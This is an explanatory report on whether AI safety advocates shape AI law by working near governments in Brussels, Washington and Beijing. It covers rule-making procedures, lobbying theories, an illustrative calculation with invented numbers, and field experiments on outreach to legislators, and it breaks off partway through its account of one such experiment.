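# Does working near governments help AI safety advocates shape AI law? The evidence from the EU, the United States and China

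## How AI rules are written in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

Safety advocates try to shape law and policy to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or systems that their developers can no longer control. They include researchers, charities, campaign groups and some AI companies. Much of the law they want to shape comes from the European Union (EU), which writes its rules in Brussels; the United States, which writes federal rules in Washington and state laws in fifty state capitals; and China, which writes its national rules in Beijing. Some advocates believe that people who care about these risks should move to those cities, or pay others to live there, because outsiders who work close to a government shape its rules.

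That advice joins three claims, and each can fail without the others:

- Nearness brings access: people who live near the officials get more contact with them than people who do not.
- Access changes text: the contact leads to different words in the rule.
- The changed text makes AI safer: companies behave differently because of those words, and the new behaviour reduces the danger.

Access here means contact with the people who draft or decide rules, such as meetings, calls and seats on expert groups. Influence means a change in a rule that would not have happened without the person or group credited with it. Either can occur without the other, and this happens more often than advocates' annual reports suggest. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* ran a long article, which went viral, about food-delivery riders who ran red lights to meet time limits set by the apps' algorithms.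 China's 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms includes a provision that protects workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, reports that advisers who worked on the draft said the article and the outcry prompted that protection. The journalists influenced the rule through public anger, not through meetings with the regulator. The delivery companies then loosened their time limits, but Sheehan adds that, on anecdotal evidence, riders still work in gruelling and precarious conditions, so it is unclear how much the provision has helped them.

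Cases where an advocate has access but no influence are harder to spot. Suppose she meets an official six times, the clause she wanted appears, and she reports a success. The official may already have planned to write that clause before they met.

### Forms of placement

Placement means having staff who live and work where a government writes its rules. Usually, an outside organisation opens an office in Brussels or Washington and hires people who follow draft rules, know the government staff and can attend meetings at short notice. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) comes from a similar arrangement in China, a project co-financed by the European Commission and the European standards bodies that keeps a European standards expert there to gather news and make contacts.

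Placement can also mean working inside the government as a permanent official, a technical specialist on a temporary contract, or a foundation-funded fellow in a legislator's office. Insiders may write the official text, which no lobbyist does. But they must serve the institution, and conflict-of-interest rules limit what they can do for former colleagues. Pay is another obstacle. *The EU AI Act*, a 2024 analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), estimated that the technical experts the EU's AI regulator needs can earn up to ten times as much in the private sector as the regulator offers.

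An organisation can also work without either form of placement. Its staff can live elsewhere and travel in for hearings and meetings, or work entirely from afar through written comments, video calls, published research and the press. Placement should be judged against these alternatives, so an office in Brussels has to achieve more than the same people could achieve with the same money from London or Berkeley.

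### Brussels

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may propose an EU law. National leaders can press for one, but a Commission department writes the first draft. Before drafting, the department normally assesses the likely costs and benefits and publishes a call for evidence and an open consultation, which anyone may answer online. It also takes advice outside the online consultation, including from expert groups whose members the Commission chooses. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) lists national governments, public opinion, lobbying groups and think tanks among the sources of input to the proposal.

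Two bodies with equal power then rewrite the draft. One is the European Parliament, where a committee assigns the draft to one of its members, the rapporteur, who writes a report proposing changes. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to follow the draft. Members propose amendments, sometimes thousands on a big law, and the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs negotiate these into compromises that the committee votes on. Advocates often send members' assistants amendments that are already worded. They can do this by e-mail if they understand the draft well, but they need more than that to know which shadow rapporteur is undecided about which article in a given week.

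The other body is the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states. A working party of attachés, civil servants posted to Brussels by their governments, does the detailed work. The country holding the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, drafts successive compromise texts. Ambassadors settle most of what the attachés cannot, and ministers adopt the result. Because the attachés take their instructions from home, an advocate with good contacts in a ministry in Paris or Warsaw may be better placed to influence a Council vote than one who lives in Brussels.

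Parliament and the Council reconcile their two texts in the trilogue, a closed negotiation with the Commission to agree the final wording. Formally, the procedure has up to three readings, with a conciliation committee if the two legislators still disagree after the second. As Arda explains, trilogues are informal and can take place at any stage, and in practice most EU laws are agreed in one before the first reading ends. The negotiators work from a document with a column for each institution's position and one for the compromise. There is no consultation on the compromise text. Drafts leak, and people with a contact in one of the negotiating teams tend to see them first.

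Drafting continues after a law is adopted. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes the EU's AI Act as "adaptive legislation", whose drafters deliberately left many details vague so that later texts could follow the technology. Some of that detail comes from the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI (GPAI). This is the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how GPAI providers can show that they comply with the Act. If a provider falls short, the Office can demand access to the model, require further safeguards, impose fines or, in extreme cases, force the model off the EU market. National authorities enforce most of the rules for other AI systems.

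European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, add more detail. The law requires, for example, that people "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, and a technical standard has to turn that into something an engineer can check. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. CFG notes that national representatives, industry associations and civil society organisations may all contribute. Most experts join through a national standards institute, and the work takes years, which favours whoever can pay someone to keep attending. MLCommons, an organisation that builds AI benchmarks and takes part in international standards work, repeats the truism that "standards are made by those in the room". It was recruiting participants at the time, so the quote is better evidence of what insiders believe than of who actually influences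 the standards.

### Washington and the state capitals

Only a member of Congress may introduce a bill, but the text usually comes from the member's own staff or from committee staff, who work for either the committee's chair or its senior member from the other party. Lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn the policy into statutory language. The chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing, which witnesses to invite and when the committee votes on amendments. Anyone may send a letter or offer a written statement for the record, but staff don't have to act on it or reply.

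Most bills die in committee. Both chambers must pass the rest in identical wording before the president signs or vetoes them. Party leaders often fold smaller measures into a large bill that Congress has to pass, usually the annual defence authorisation, and a handful of members and their staff settle the wording in private. For outsiders, this process is much like an EU trilogue, except that they get less warning.

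Where Congress has given an agency power to make binding rules, the agency generally has to use notice and comment, which means publishing a proposed rule and considering written comments before making it final. Anyone, anywhere, may comment, and the window often lasts 30 to 60 days. The agency has to respond to the significant points, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Few other procedures give comments from outsiders this much legal weight. Personal contact matters before the proposal is published, when agency staff sound out interested groups, and again while the White House reviews the draft, when its regulatory review office grants meetings to outsiders who ask for one. Most guidance and voluntary standards are exempt from notice and comment, although agencies often invite comments on them anyway.

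Executive orders have no such procedure. White House staff write the order, other departments check it, and the president signs it. Nobody has to publish a draft. But an order mostly gives instructions to agencies, and the public may get a chance to submit written comments when those agencies carry them out. Chun and colleagues count over 100 tasks across more than 50 federal entities in President Biden's AI order of October 2023, and several of those tasks led to public requests for comment. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so any wording an advocate got into it had influence for about fifteen months.

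In a state legislature, the bill's sponsor controls the draft, with help from the legislature's lawyers and a much smaller staff than Congress has. Many legislatures sit for only a few months of the year, and many let any member of the public speak at a committee hearing, which Congress does not. A bill can change a good deal before it passes. One California AI bill went through ten major revisions before the legislature passed it in 2024. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and if it becomes law, the state's attorney general usually enforces it. A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption, so advocates in Sacramento or Albany have reason to watch Washington too.

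### Beijing

China's rules form a hierarchy. Laws passed by the legislature rank highest, followed by regulations of the State Council (the cabinet) and then rules of individual ministries and agencies. Technical standards fill in the detail. Most of China's binding AI rules so far come from agencies, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which belongs to both the Communist Party and the government. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes the CAC as a hub that writes the draft, borrows experts from institutes under other ministries, and brings those ministries in as co-signatories at the end. The usual co-signatories are the ministries of industry and public security and, on some rules, the market regulator.

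One of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus leads the work on each rule, and the bureau's head tends to call on people he or she already knows. The agency has limited expertise in the technical and legal detail of AI, so it consults widely. Sheehan found that a single rule may involve more than a hundred outside experts from universities, think tanks and companies. The CAC asks some of them to "take the pen" and draft parts of the text, which gives them a closer role than most outsiders have in Brussels or Washington.

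The CAC sends a draft first to its other bureaus, then to other ministries, and only then to the public. After the public comments, the ministries see a revised version before the final text appears. Anyone who relies on the public consultation is therefore commenting on a text that the bureaucracy has already negotiated twice. Sheehan reconstructed this sequence from the rules of 2021 and 2022, partly by talking to advisers, and he warns that most of the process happens in private and varies from rule to rule. The CAC also enforces the rules it writes. It keeps a registry of algorithms, summons company managers and has ordered app stores to block downloads of an offending app.

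State Council regulations follow a more formal path, set out in NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council’s Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025). A project gets onto the annual legislative plan, an agency drafts the text, the Ministry of Justice reviews and revises it, and the State Council approves it before the premier signs. Under the 2017 procedure, the drafting agency generally had to take public comments for at least 30 days, unless the State Council decided otherwise. A revised procedure took effect on 1 July 2026, and Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026) reports that it speeds up urgent regulations of limited scope.

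China's main lawmaking body is usually the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which has about 170 members and legislates when the full congress of nearly 3,000 is not in session, about 350 days a year. A State Council agency often writes the first draft of a law, but a committee of the congress or the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, which has a staff of over 200, may write it instead. According to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, a bill by default goes through three reviews at separate sessions, typically over 6 to 14 months. Between sessions, the Commission and a committee of legislators collect opinions and revise the bill. Public consultation is now the norm. For bills bound for the full congress, the National People's Congress (2021) rules of procedure set a comment period of generally at least 30 days, unless the Standing Committee's leaders decide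 not to publish the bill. Party leaders make the final decision on major issues, and the Standing Committee is unlikely to depart from it.

Advocates can also try to influence legislation through delegates to the National People's Congress. Thirty delegates together can submit a bill, and a single delegate can send a "suggestion" to a ministry, which must reply. Delegates' bills almost never reach a vote. After one bill called for a general AI law, the committee in charge promised to study the question and to urge the relevant agencies to take up the bill's proposals, according to NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024). China still had no such law in November 2026. In its plan for the year, translated in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation,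 but the laws that the Standing Committee adopted on 6 November, listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), did not include a general AI law.

Standards are the least visible layer of AI rules and perhaps the most accessible to companies. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set up a working group on AI security in the spring of 2026 under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC counted 89 member organisations, among them the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Dell and Siemens. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026) records that members must be legal entities registered in China, so these companies need their subsidiaries to take part, and a foreign charity without a Chinese entity cannot join.

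Members can gain a lot of influence over a standard. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting of a planned mandatory standard for AI agents, which the CAC proposed. Most participants have less influence over the text. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's May meeting in Shanghai, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), and 16 proposed standards were under consideration. All of them had access, but the attendance figures don't show whose wording was kept. Outsiders can submit comments when TC260 publishes a draft. In 2025, the comment window for its plan of AI security standards ran from 26 January to 21 February, which included the Lunar New Year holiday (SESEC, 2025).

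### Entry points compared

| Step | Who holds the pen | Open to anyone in writing | Depends on contact, membership or invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: proposal | Commission department | Call for evidence, consultation | Expert groups, meetings with officials |
| EU: Parliament | Rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs | Letters and suggested amendments, with no duty to reply | Meetings with members and assistants, hearings |
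| EU: Council | Presidency, with national attachés | Letters to national ministries, with no duty to reply | Meetings with attachés and ministries |
| EU: trilogue | Negotiators of the three institutions | No formal route | Contacts in a negotiating team |
| EU: after adoption | AI Office, standards bodies | Consultations, comments on draft standards | Expert work on codes, seats on standards committees |
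| US: Congress | Members' and committee staff | Letters, statements for the record | Staff meetings, invited testimony |
| US: agency rule | Agency staff | Notice and comment, with a duty to consider | Talks before the proposal, White House review meetings |
| US: executive order | White House staff | No formal route before signature | Contacts in the White House and agencies |
| US: state law | Sponsor's office, legislature's lawyers | Letters to the sponsor and committee | Meetings with members; many hearings let anyone speak |
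| China: agency rule | CAC bureau, with chosen experts | Comments on the published draft | Expert consultation, drafting groups |
| China: State Council regulation | Drafting agency, then Ministry of Justice | Comments on the draft, with exceptions | Consultation by the drafting agency |
| China: national law | Lead drafting body, then Legislative Affairs Commission | Comments on published drafts | Consultation during drafting, a delegate's bill or suggestion |
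| China: TC260 standard | Lead drafting organisation | Comments on published drafts | Working-group membership, for entities registered in China |

In all three systems, outsiders can comment on many binding rules, but mostly after a draft exists. The main exception is the EU's calls for evidence, which come before the draft. Outsiders have no formal way to submit written comments during the trilogue, during last-minute bargaining in Congress, before the president signs an executive order, or during the CAC's rounds with other ministries. If working near a government has an advantage over sending a well-timed letter, it should show up at these steps, though a closed negotiation can exclude nearby advocates as well as those abroad.

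## Arguments for and against working near a government

Political scientists and economists have several theories of why lobbying works, and some give more reason than others to live near officials. Most of the theorists had professional lobbyists in Washington in mind, so their ideas apply less well to a safety charity in Brussels, and much less well in Beijing.

### When officials should believe an advocate

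Informational lobbying means trying to change a decision by giving officials facts and arguments, without offering money or votes. Officials have reason to doubt what an advocate tells them because they know the advocate wants something. A charity that campaigns for stricter testing of AI models, for example, might call for it whatever the evidence showed.

Potters and van Winden (1992), in *Lobbying and asymmetric information*, modelled this problem as a game in which the group knows something that the policymaker does not, and the policymaker knows that the group may mislead her. If their interests partly conflict, lobbying can inform her only if the group must give something up to send its message and wants the policy most when she would want it too.

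An example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous, and she would require outside testing only if she put the chance above 50%. The charity values the requirement at 10 if the models are dangerous and at 3 if they are safe. If talking to her is free, the charity asks for the requirement in both cases, so she learns nothing from the request and stays at 30%. Now suppose she will consider only a detailed study that costs the charity 5. The charity pays for the study if the models are dangerous, since 10 is more than 5, but not if they are safe, since 3 is less than 5, so receiving the study is evidence of danger. If the two values were swapped, as they might be for a company that mainly wants to burden its rivals, the same study would give her no reason to act. This is why Potters and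 van Winden conclude that the characteristics of the group, rather than the content of its message, can change the decision.

None of this requires the charity to be nearby. Paying for an expensive office in Brussels shows that the charity is committed to the subject, but it doesn't show that a particular warning is true, because the rent is the same either way.

Repeated contact can also keep an advocate honest. *Who Lobbies Whom?*, a working paper on which groups approach policymakers directly and which hire lobbyists, shows that the promise of future access can give a group a reason to tell the truth, since a false claim that wins one argument may lose the group every later meeting. But this works only for groups whose issues often become politically prominent, because the others cannot count on future meetings. Both sides must also expect the relationship to last, though they can maintain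 it by telephone.

*Information, Access and Contributions* (Lohmann 1993) presents a model in which groups whose interests match those of a policymaker's constituents get access without contributing and report truthfully, while groups whose interests conflict with theirs must make a contribution to be believed. If this is right, a safety charity with no money for contributions should start with politicians whose voters already worry about AI, wherever its staff live.

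### Saving officials time

Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, in *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, start from the view that politicians lack time more than expertise. A politician could find out whether a request deserves her support, but investigating would take up her staff's time. In their model the average request isn't worth granting, so she refuses unless she learns more. A lobbyist can save her the investigation by checking the request first, provided she trusts him to turn bad clients away. Each extra client brings him a fee, which tempts him to accept bad ones, but doing so damages her trust. Lobbyists who care about the policy itself find it easier to turn bad clients away.

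The paper tests this theory using the reports that US law requires from lobbyists for foreign clients, which list individual contacts with politicians. In the filings from 2007 to 2010, lobbyists were more likely to contact politicians whose ideology was close to their own. But among the pairs of lobbyists and politicians who were in contact, those closer in ideology involved fewer clients. That fits the theory, though strongly ideological lobbyists may simply attract fewer clients. For a safety advocate, this implies that she should sometimes meet an official without asking for anything, and should tell her colleagues when an idea is too weak to present. Her reputation for doing so matters more than how close her office is to the government.

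*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which looks wasteful if the aim is to buy votes or change minds. It argues that lobbyists mostly help these legislators do more towards goals they already have, by providing labour as well as information. Influencing a bill takes work, and legislators have too few staff for all the issues they care about. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can supply research, political intelligence and drafting.

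The effect of an advocate's help depends on its form. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a legislator's office spends ten hours a month on AI. An advocate who writes a speech the office would have written anyway might save it five hours, but the office may spend most of them on farm policy. If she instead offers an hour of her own work for every hour the legislator's assistant spends on a testing amendment, ten of his hours produce twenty hours of work. AI becomes a better use of his time, so he may drop other work for it. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant and think it is the more realistic picture. Only the legislator can offer the amendment and bargain with colleagues, so lobbyists have to work "with and through a member's office".

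The theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those who control a committee's agenda, and will seldom approach undecided legislators. It also predicts that public interest groups with no money or voters to offer will get access, because their research is useful. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but think the conditions for this are uncommon. A small AI safety charity can therefore get access, but it can help only legislators who already care about severe AI risks, and a committee may have none.

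This theory gives the best reason of any to be nearby. An assistant who is reworking an amendment before a vote needs help that afternoon, and a count of who supports it can be out of date within days. But advocates can easily send research and draft text by e-mail. They have to be available at the right hours and already have the assistant's trust. Both are easier in the same city but possible from another.

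### Arriving before the draft

Advocates who wait for a published draft may find that officials have already settled the main questions. In the United States, many federal departments largely block private conversations about a rule after they publish the proposal, but not before. Courts also tend to object when a final rule goes beyond the scope of the proposal.

Yackee (2011), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, examined private contact with officials about 19 transport rules before there was a proposal. Her team surveyed 133 people who had sent written comments at that stage. Of the 126 who said whether they had also communicated with officials off the public record, 49 had, and 69% of those had met officials face to face. About half of the 49 thought the contact had a moderate to large effect. Yackee compared what each person wanted with the direction in which the rule moved, and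 found that private contact could matter even after she controlled for other ways of taking part. She also found suggestive evidence that it helped to get unwanted rules withdrawn.

One of her measures, the respondents' own rating of how much their contact affected the rule, has a problem. The survey took place after the agencies had finished, and people who got what they wanted may have been more inclined to credit themselves. The rules were also unusual in that the agencies had already issued an early public call for views.

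Yackee's figures show that people can get early access without living in the capital. Only 23% of her respondents, or about 31 people, had a postcode in the Washington area. Even if all of them had private contact with officials, at least 18 of the 49 respondents who had such contact came from elsewhere. Some of those may have had colleagues or hired lobbyists in Washington, so an office there could still have helped.

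Lobbying early helps some groups more than others. *Is there a first mover advantage in lobbying?* (2023) draws on a survey of interest groups that lobbied on Covid-19 policies in ten European democracies. Timing was an important predictor of influence, but groups that a policy hardly affected could not benefit from moving early as affected groups could. The advantage also varied with the number of staff a group had. A safety charity has no product for an AI law to regulate, so officials may treat it as barely affected, and an early start might help it less than it would help a developer. Findings from an emergency like Covid-19 are at best a rough guide to lobbying on a law that takes years.

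In *Informational Lobbying*, Lerner (2020) reviewed research on the US Congress and was 85% confident that informational lobbying can change policy at all. He was 70% confident that a dollar spent opposing a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent supporting one, but warned that the evidence was considerably worse than in other areas of social science. If the second claim is right, advocates who want new safety duties have a harder job than those who defend an existing law against repeal or preemption.

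### Choosing a capital

The argument for working in Brussels starts with the size of the EU market. About 450 million people live in the EU, and a company that wants to sell AI to them has to follow EU rules wherever it is based. The spread of those rules abroad is called the Brussels Effect. It is *de facto* when companies apply the rules worldwide, usually because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and *de jure* when other governments copy the rules into their own law.

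In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expected both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect for parts of the proposed AI Act. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely at large US technology companies with systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. They made this forecast before the EU had settled its rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI), which matter more to people worried about severe risks.

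Whether companies apply a GPAI rule worldwide probably depends on what it requires. A developer can release a model later in Europe or switch off some features there. It is much harder to follow a training rule only in Europe, because the company normally trains a model once for all its markets. An advocate who is counting on the Brussels Effect therefore has more reason to care about duties that apply before release than about rules on which features European users get.

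The de jure Brussels Effect looks weaker than it did in 2022. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the US federal government as asserting influence over the whole AI industry, mainly to win a race with China. California and New York have passed AI laws, but CERRE finds these broadly consistent with the Biden administration's approach, so they are poor evidence that Americans are copying EU law. Countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore favour international harmonisation and non-binding rules. CERRE recommends that the EU build a common approach with them and move towards more moderate state control. If the EU's rules have to spread through negotiation, market forces are spreading them less than the Brussels Effect implies. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI in Europe, supported the project, although CERRE states that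 its sponsors are not responsible for the contents.

By early 2022, people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct careers and donations to where they do the most good, were debating the case for EU work. Supporters pointed out that the EU's treaties contain the precautionary principle, that the EU takes part in many international bodies on AI, and that European citizens would find it hard to get influential posts in Washington. They also argued that officials' trust takes years to earn, so people who work on minor files today will have contacts when a more important decision comes.

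The case against working near EU institutions was that Europe has few of the leading developers and little say over military AI, and that its laws might come too late if dangerous systems arrive within about five years. European rules might also slow US companies more than Chinese ones, because US companies earn more in Europe. Supporters' argument from timing was somewhat stronger in 2022, when the EU was still choosing basic definitions for its AI law that might last for decades. Most of the opportunities to influence the law are now in standards, guidance and amendments.

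The main argument for working in Washington is that the US government has legal authority over the developers themselves. CERRE notes that the most advanced models appear to come from a few mostly US-based firms. Investment is also concentrated in the United States. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. Congress could regulate how these companies train models and use them internally, even if they never sold one in Europe. But it has to pass a law first, and an office in Washington achieves little while Congress is deadlocked. Advocates can turn to New York or to California, where many of the developers have their headquarters. CERRE describes the tension between state and federal policy as unresolved, so federal preemption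 of state laws remains a risk.

The Chinese government has more direct control over its companies than the US government or the EU has over theirs. According to CERRE, the Chinese state exercises strong control, private firms are effectively subordinate to its objectives, and its policy has been consistent since 2017. A safety requirement that the leadership wanted could take effect quickly, and it would reach Chinese developers more fully than any rule from Washington or Brussels. The same control leaves outsiders little room to change what the leadership wants. Chinese experts whom the CAC already consults, rather than foreigners who move to Beijing for the purpose, are best placed to try.

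Advocates could also work in several capitals instead of relying on one. Kerry and colleagues defend spreading AI governance across many institutions, because other efforts can continue when one fails. They are writing about governments and international bodies, but the reasoning also applies to advocacy groups, at least large ones. A group with six staff and three offices would have two people in each, and one resignation could end most of its relationships in that office's city.

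### A worked example

One way to compare postings is to multiply three quantities:

expected effect = chance of a rule soon × change in its content due to presence × share of frontier development it binds

"Frontier development" means work on the most capable models. The change in content is measured from 0 to 100, where 0 is the text that would have resulted if the same staff had worked from home and 100 is everything the advocates wanted. All the numbers in the table are invented.

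| Posting | Chance of a rule within two years | Change due to presence (points) | Share of frontier development bound | Expected effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Washington | 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| Beijing | 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

The shares add up to more than one because an American company that sells in Europe can fall under both US and EU rules. On these numbers, Brussels ranks first, mainly because a European rule is much more likely than a federal one.

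If the Brussels Effect is weaker than assumed, companies may follow the European rule only in a separate European version. If the share that the rule binds then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the result for Brussels drops to 0.80 and Washington comes first. The two postings tie at a share of 0.32. Washington would also overtake the original Brussels figure if the chance of a federal rule rose above about 31%. Beijing would need a change of more than 14 points, which is implausible for a foreign charity but perhaps not for a Chinese researcher whom the CAC has asked to draft part of the text.

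The formula is more useful for finding which assumption determines the answer than for producing a reliable estimate. Its terms aren't independent, since a rule that binds more companies will provoke more opposition, which lowers its chance of passing. It also covers only the text of a law, so five points of change in a clause that nobody enforces would count as much as five points in one that makes companies delay a dangerous model.

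### Objections and replies

Extra staff may add little in a capital that already has plenty of them. If nine groups have briefed a legislator on an amendment, a tenth briefing probably won't change it. In early 2022, people in the effective altruism movement counted only about five of their own working full-time on AI governance in the EU. Some thought this made a sixth person unusually valuable, while others thought that person would have too few colleagues and too little secure funding to get much done. Both could be right if each new person helps the others until the group covers the main institutions, and adds less after that. Joining a crowded debate may also be worthwhile, because Lerner is 60% confident that the balance of groups or spending on each side influences the outcome. Under the subsidy theory, extra staff are useful if some allies still lack help, which may be true even in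 a city full of advocates.

Remote contact is a more serious alternative to working near a government, because it is cheaper. A specialist in London can speak to offices in Brussels and Washington on the same day without paying a second rent. Yackee argues that private conversation beats written input because the two sides can question each other, but she counts telephone calls as private conversation. Her figure for face-to-face meetings shows how people lobbied in the early 2000s and does not show that meeting worked better than calling. The best argument for being nearby is that people there hear about things they would not have known to ask about, such as a compromise text that has just begun to circulate. Researchers have tested the effect of briefings and meetings in experiments, but the value of hearing such news by chance is harder to measure.

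Some people would rather work inside AI companies than near governments. An engineer or safety manager can change a test this month, while a law may take years, and that difference could be decisive if dangerous systems are close. But the change covers only one company, managers can reverse it, and a competitor that skips the test may gain an advantage. The 2022 advocates of EU work added that nobody could be sure which companies would build the most dangerous systems, and that safety staff had already left one leading developer. A law can bind every developer within its reach, including those with no safety-minded staff. The two routes also depend on each other, because people drafting a rule need to know what companies can actually test, and company staff have more influence over their managers when a law supports them.

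Regulatory capture happens when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because an agency that relies on companies for technical knowledge may come to see problems as they do, and officials who hope for jobs in the industry may hesitate to offend it. CERRE warns that the state becomes vulnerable to capture when private power is concentrated. Legislative subsidies, meaning free help for overstretched officials, can make this worse, because large companies can offer far more of it than a charity can. Safety advocates reply that this is a reason to work near governments, so that officials have another source of expertise.

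But advocates can be captured too, a worry that people in AI policy also raise in interviews. An organisation that has spent years earning access risks losing it by criticising the officials who grant it. It may drop demands that officials call unrealistic, and later come to agree. The selectivity that Hirsch and colleagues describe makes this hard to notice, because an advocate who brings an official only the requests she will find worthwhile may be earning her trust or may have been captured. The organisation can publish its demands before negotiations start, so that others can see what it gave up. It can also leave public criticism to separate groups that don't need access.

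Visible lobbying can also provoke a backlash. If one party comes to see AI safety as the cause of its opponents or of a few rich donors, a larger office may turn neutral legislators against the cause. Warnings can backfire too, because an official who hears that advanced AI will bring enormous power may decide that his country must build it first. Lerner is 65% confident that lobbying is more effective when the public isn't paying attention, which favours quiet technical help over a publicity campaign. But quiet work looks worse if journalists uncover it later. Advocates can reduce the risk of a backlash by disclosing their funders and building relationships in more than one party. Staying away from the government doesn't remove the risk, since a campaign run from another country with foreign money may offend legislators more than a registered office nearby.

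## Experiments that gave legislators meetings, briefings or emails

Random assignment can show whether a meeting changed what a legislator did or merely came before it. If a researcher chooses at random which legislators receive a briefing, the two groups differ beforehand only by chance. If the groups then behave more differently than chance can explain, the briefing probably caused the difference. Political scientists call this a field experiment when the subjects are real legislators doing their ordinary work.

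The legislators who don't receive the briefing are the control group. Results often come with a 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, the briefing may have had no effect.

The field experiments in this section all took place in US legislatures, so they are indirect evidence about the EU and weaker evidence about China, where an agency writes most of the binding AI rules.

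### Emails about AI policy

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. The six versions of the email combined three kinds of content with two framings of AI, as a technological competition or as an ethical problem. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received neutral facts with a fact sheet. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

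Schiff and Schiff measured engagement, meaning whether anyone in the legislator's office clicked a link, registered for a webinar that December or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Their later article for general readers, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), gives 30% for stories. The ethical framing did as well as the economic one, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

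These percentages are relative to the control group, so the absolute change may be small. Suppose 5% of offices engaged with the control email. A 34% increase would bring that to 6.7%, or 17 more offices in every thousand. Engagement also doesn't establish influence on legislation. The person who clicked may have been an assistant, and a legislator who attended the webinar may still have voted against AI bills. The study shows that an email's content affects whether an office pays attention, which is a step before access.

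Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy. The second pattern makes the result harder to apply now, because the emails went out about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when AI was new to most legislators. Those who have since attended several AI hearings may be less interested in another email. Schiff and Schiff's experiment still appears to be the only published trial of outreach to legislators about AI policy.

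Email trials on other subjects have continued, with mixed results on which messages work. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, reports that emails about substance use research drew more engagement from policymakers when the writer mentioned having personal experience of substance use. But Loria, Pugel and colleagues (2025), in *Email outreach attracts the US policymakers' attention to climate change*, found that common advocacy techniques did not improve engagement with emails about climate. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. An AI safety group that chose its messages by counting clicks might therefore choose one that makes legislators less likely to vote for its policies.

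None of this outreach required an office in a state capital. Advocates can send emails from anywhere, so they would have little reason to move if their goal were clicks.

### Donors and senior officials

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donations help people get meetings with senior officials. CREDO, a political organisation, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members from their districts. These members had all donated to political campaigns, but CREDO randomly chose which offices to tell, so the requests differed only in what the offices knew about the visitors.

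When offices did not know about the donations, only 2.4% made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available, according to a press report quoted by Election Law Blog. Senior officials in general were available three to four times as often when the office knew it would be meeting donors. The exact ratio is uncertain, because 2.4% of even all 191 offices would be fewer than five. In a policy brief, Kalla and Broockman point out that these were ordinary donors whom the offices did not already know, and argue that big donors must get much more access. That seems likely, but the experiment didn't test it.

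An AI safety charity can make only limited use of this result. US law bars ordinary tax-exempt charities from giving to campaigns, although their supporters may donate as individuals. The visitors also lived in the member's district, but that alone seldom got them a meeting with anyone senior. The trial didn't compare them with people who worked in Washington. It shows that something other than the quality of an argument can bring access, but it didn't follow what the offices did after the meetings, so it doesn't show whether access changed a bill.

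### Researchers on call for Congress

Only one of these trials examined the wording of bills. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which connects academics with congressional staff, in the area of child and family policy. They recruited 96 offices and 226 researchers in 2019 and randomly assigned both groups.

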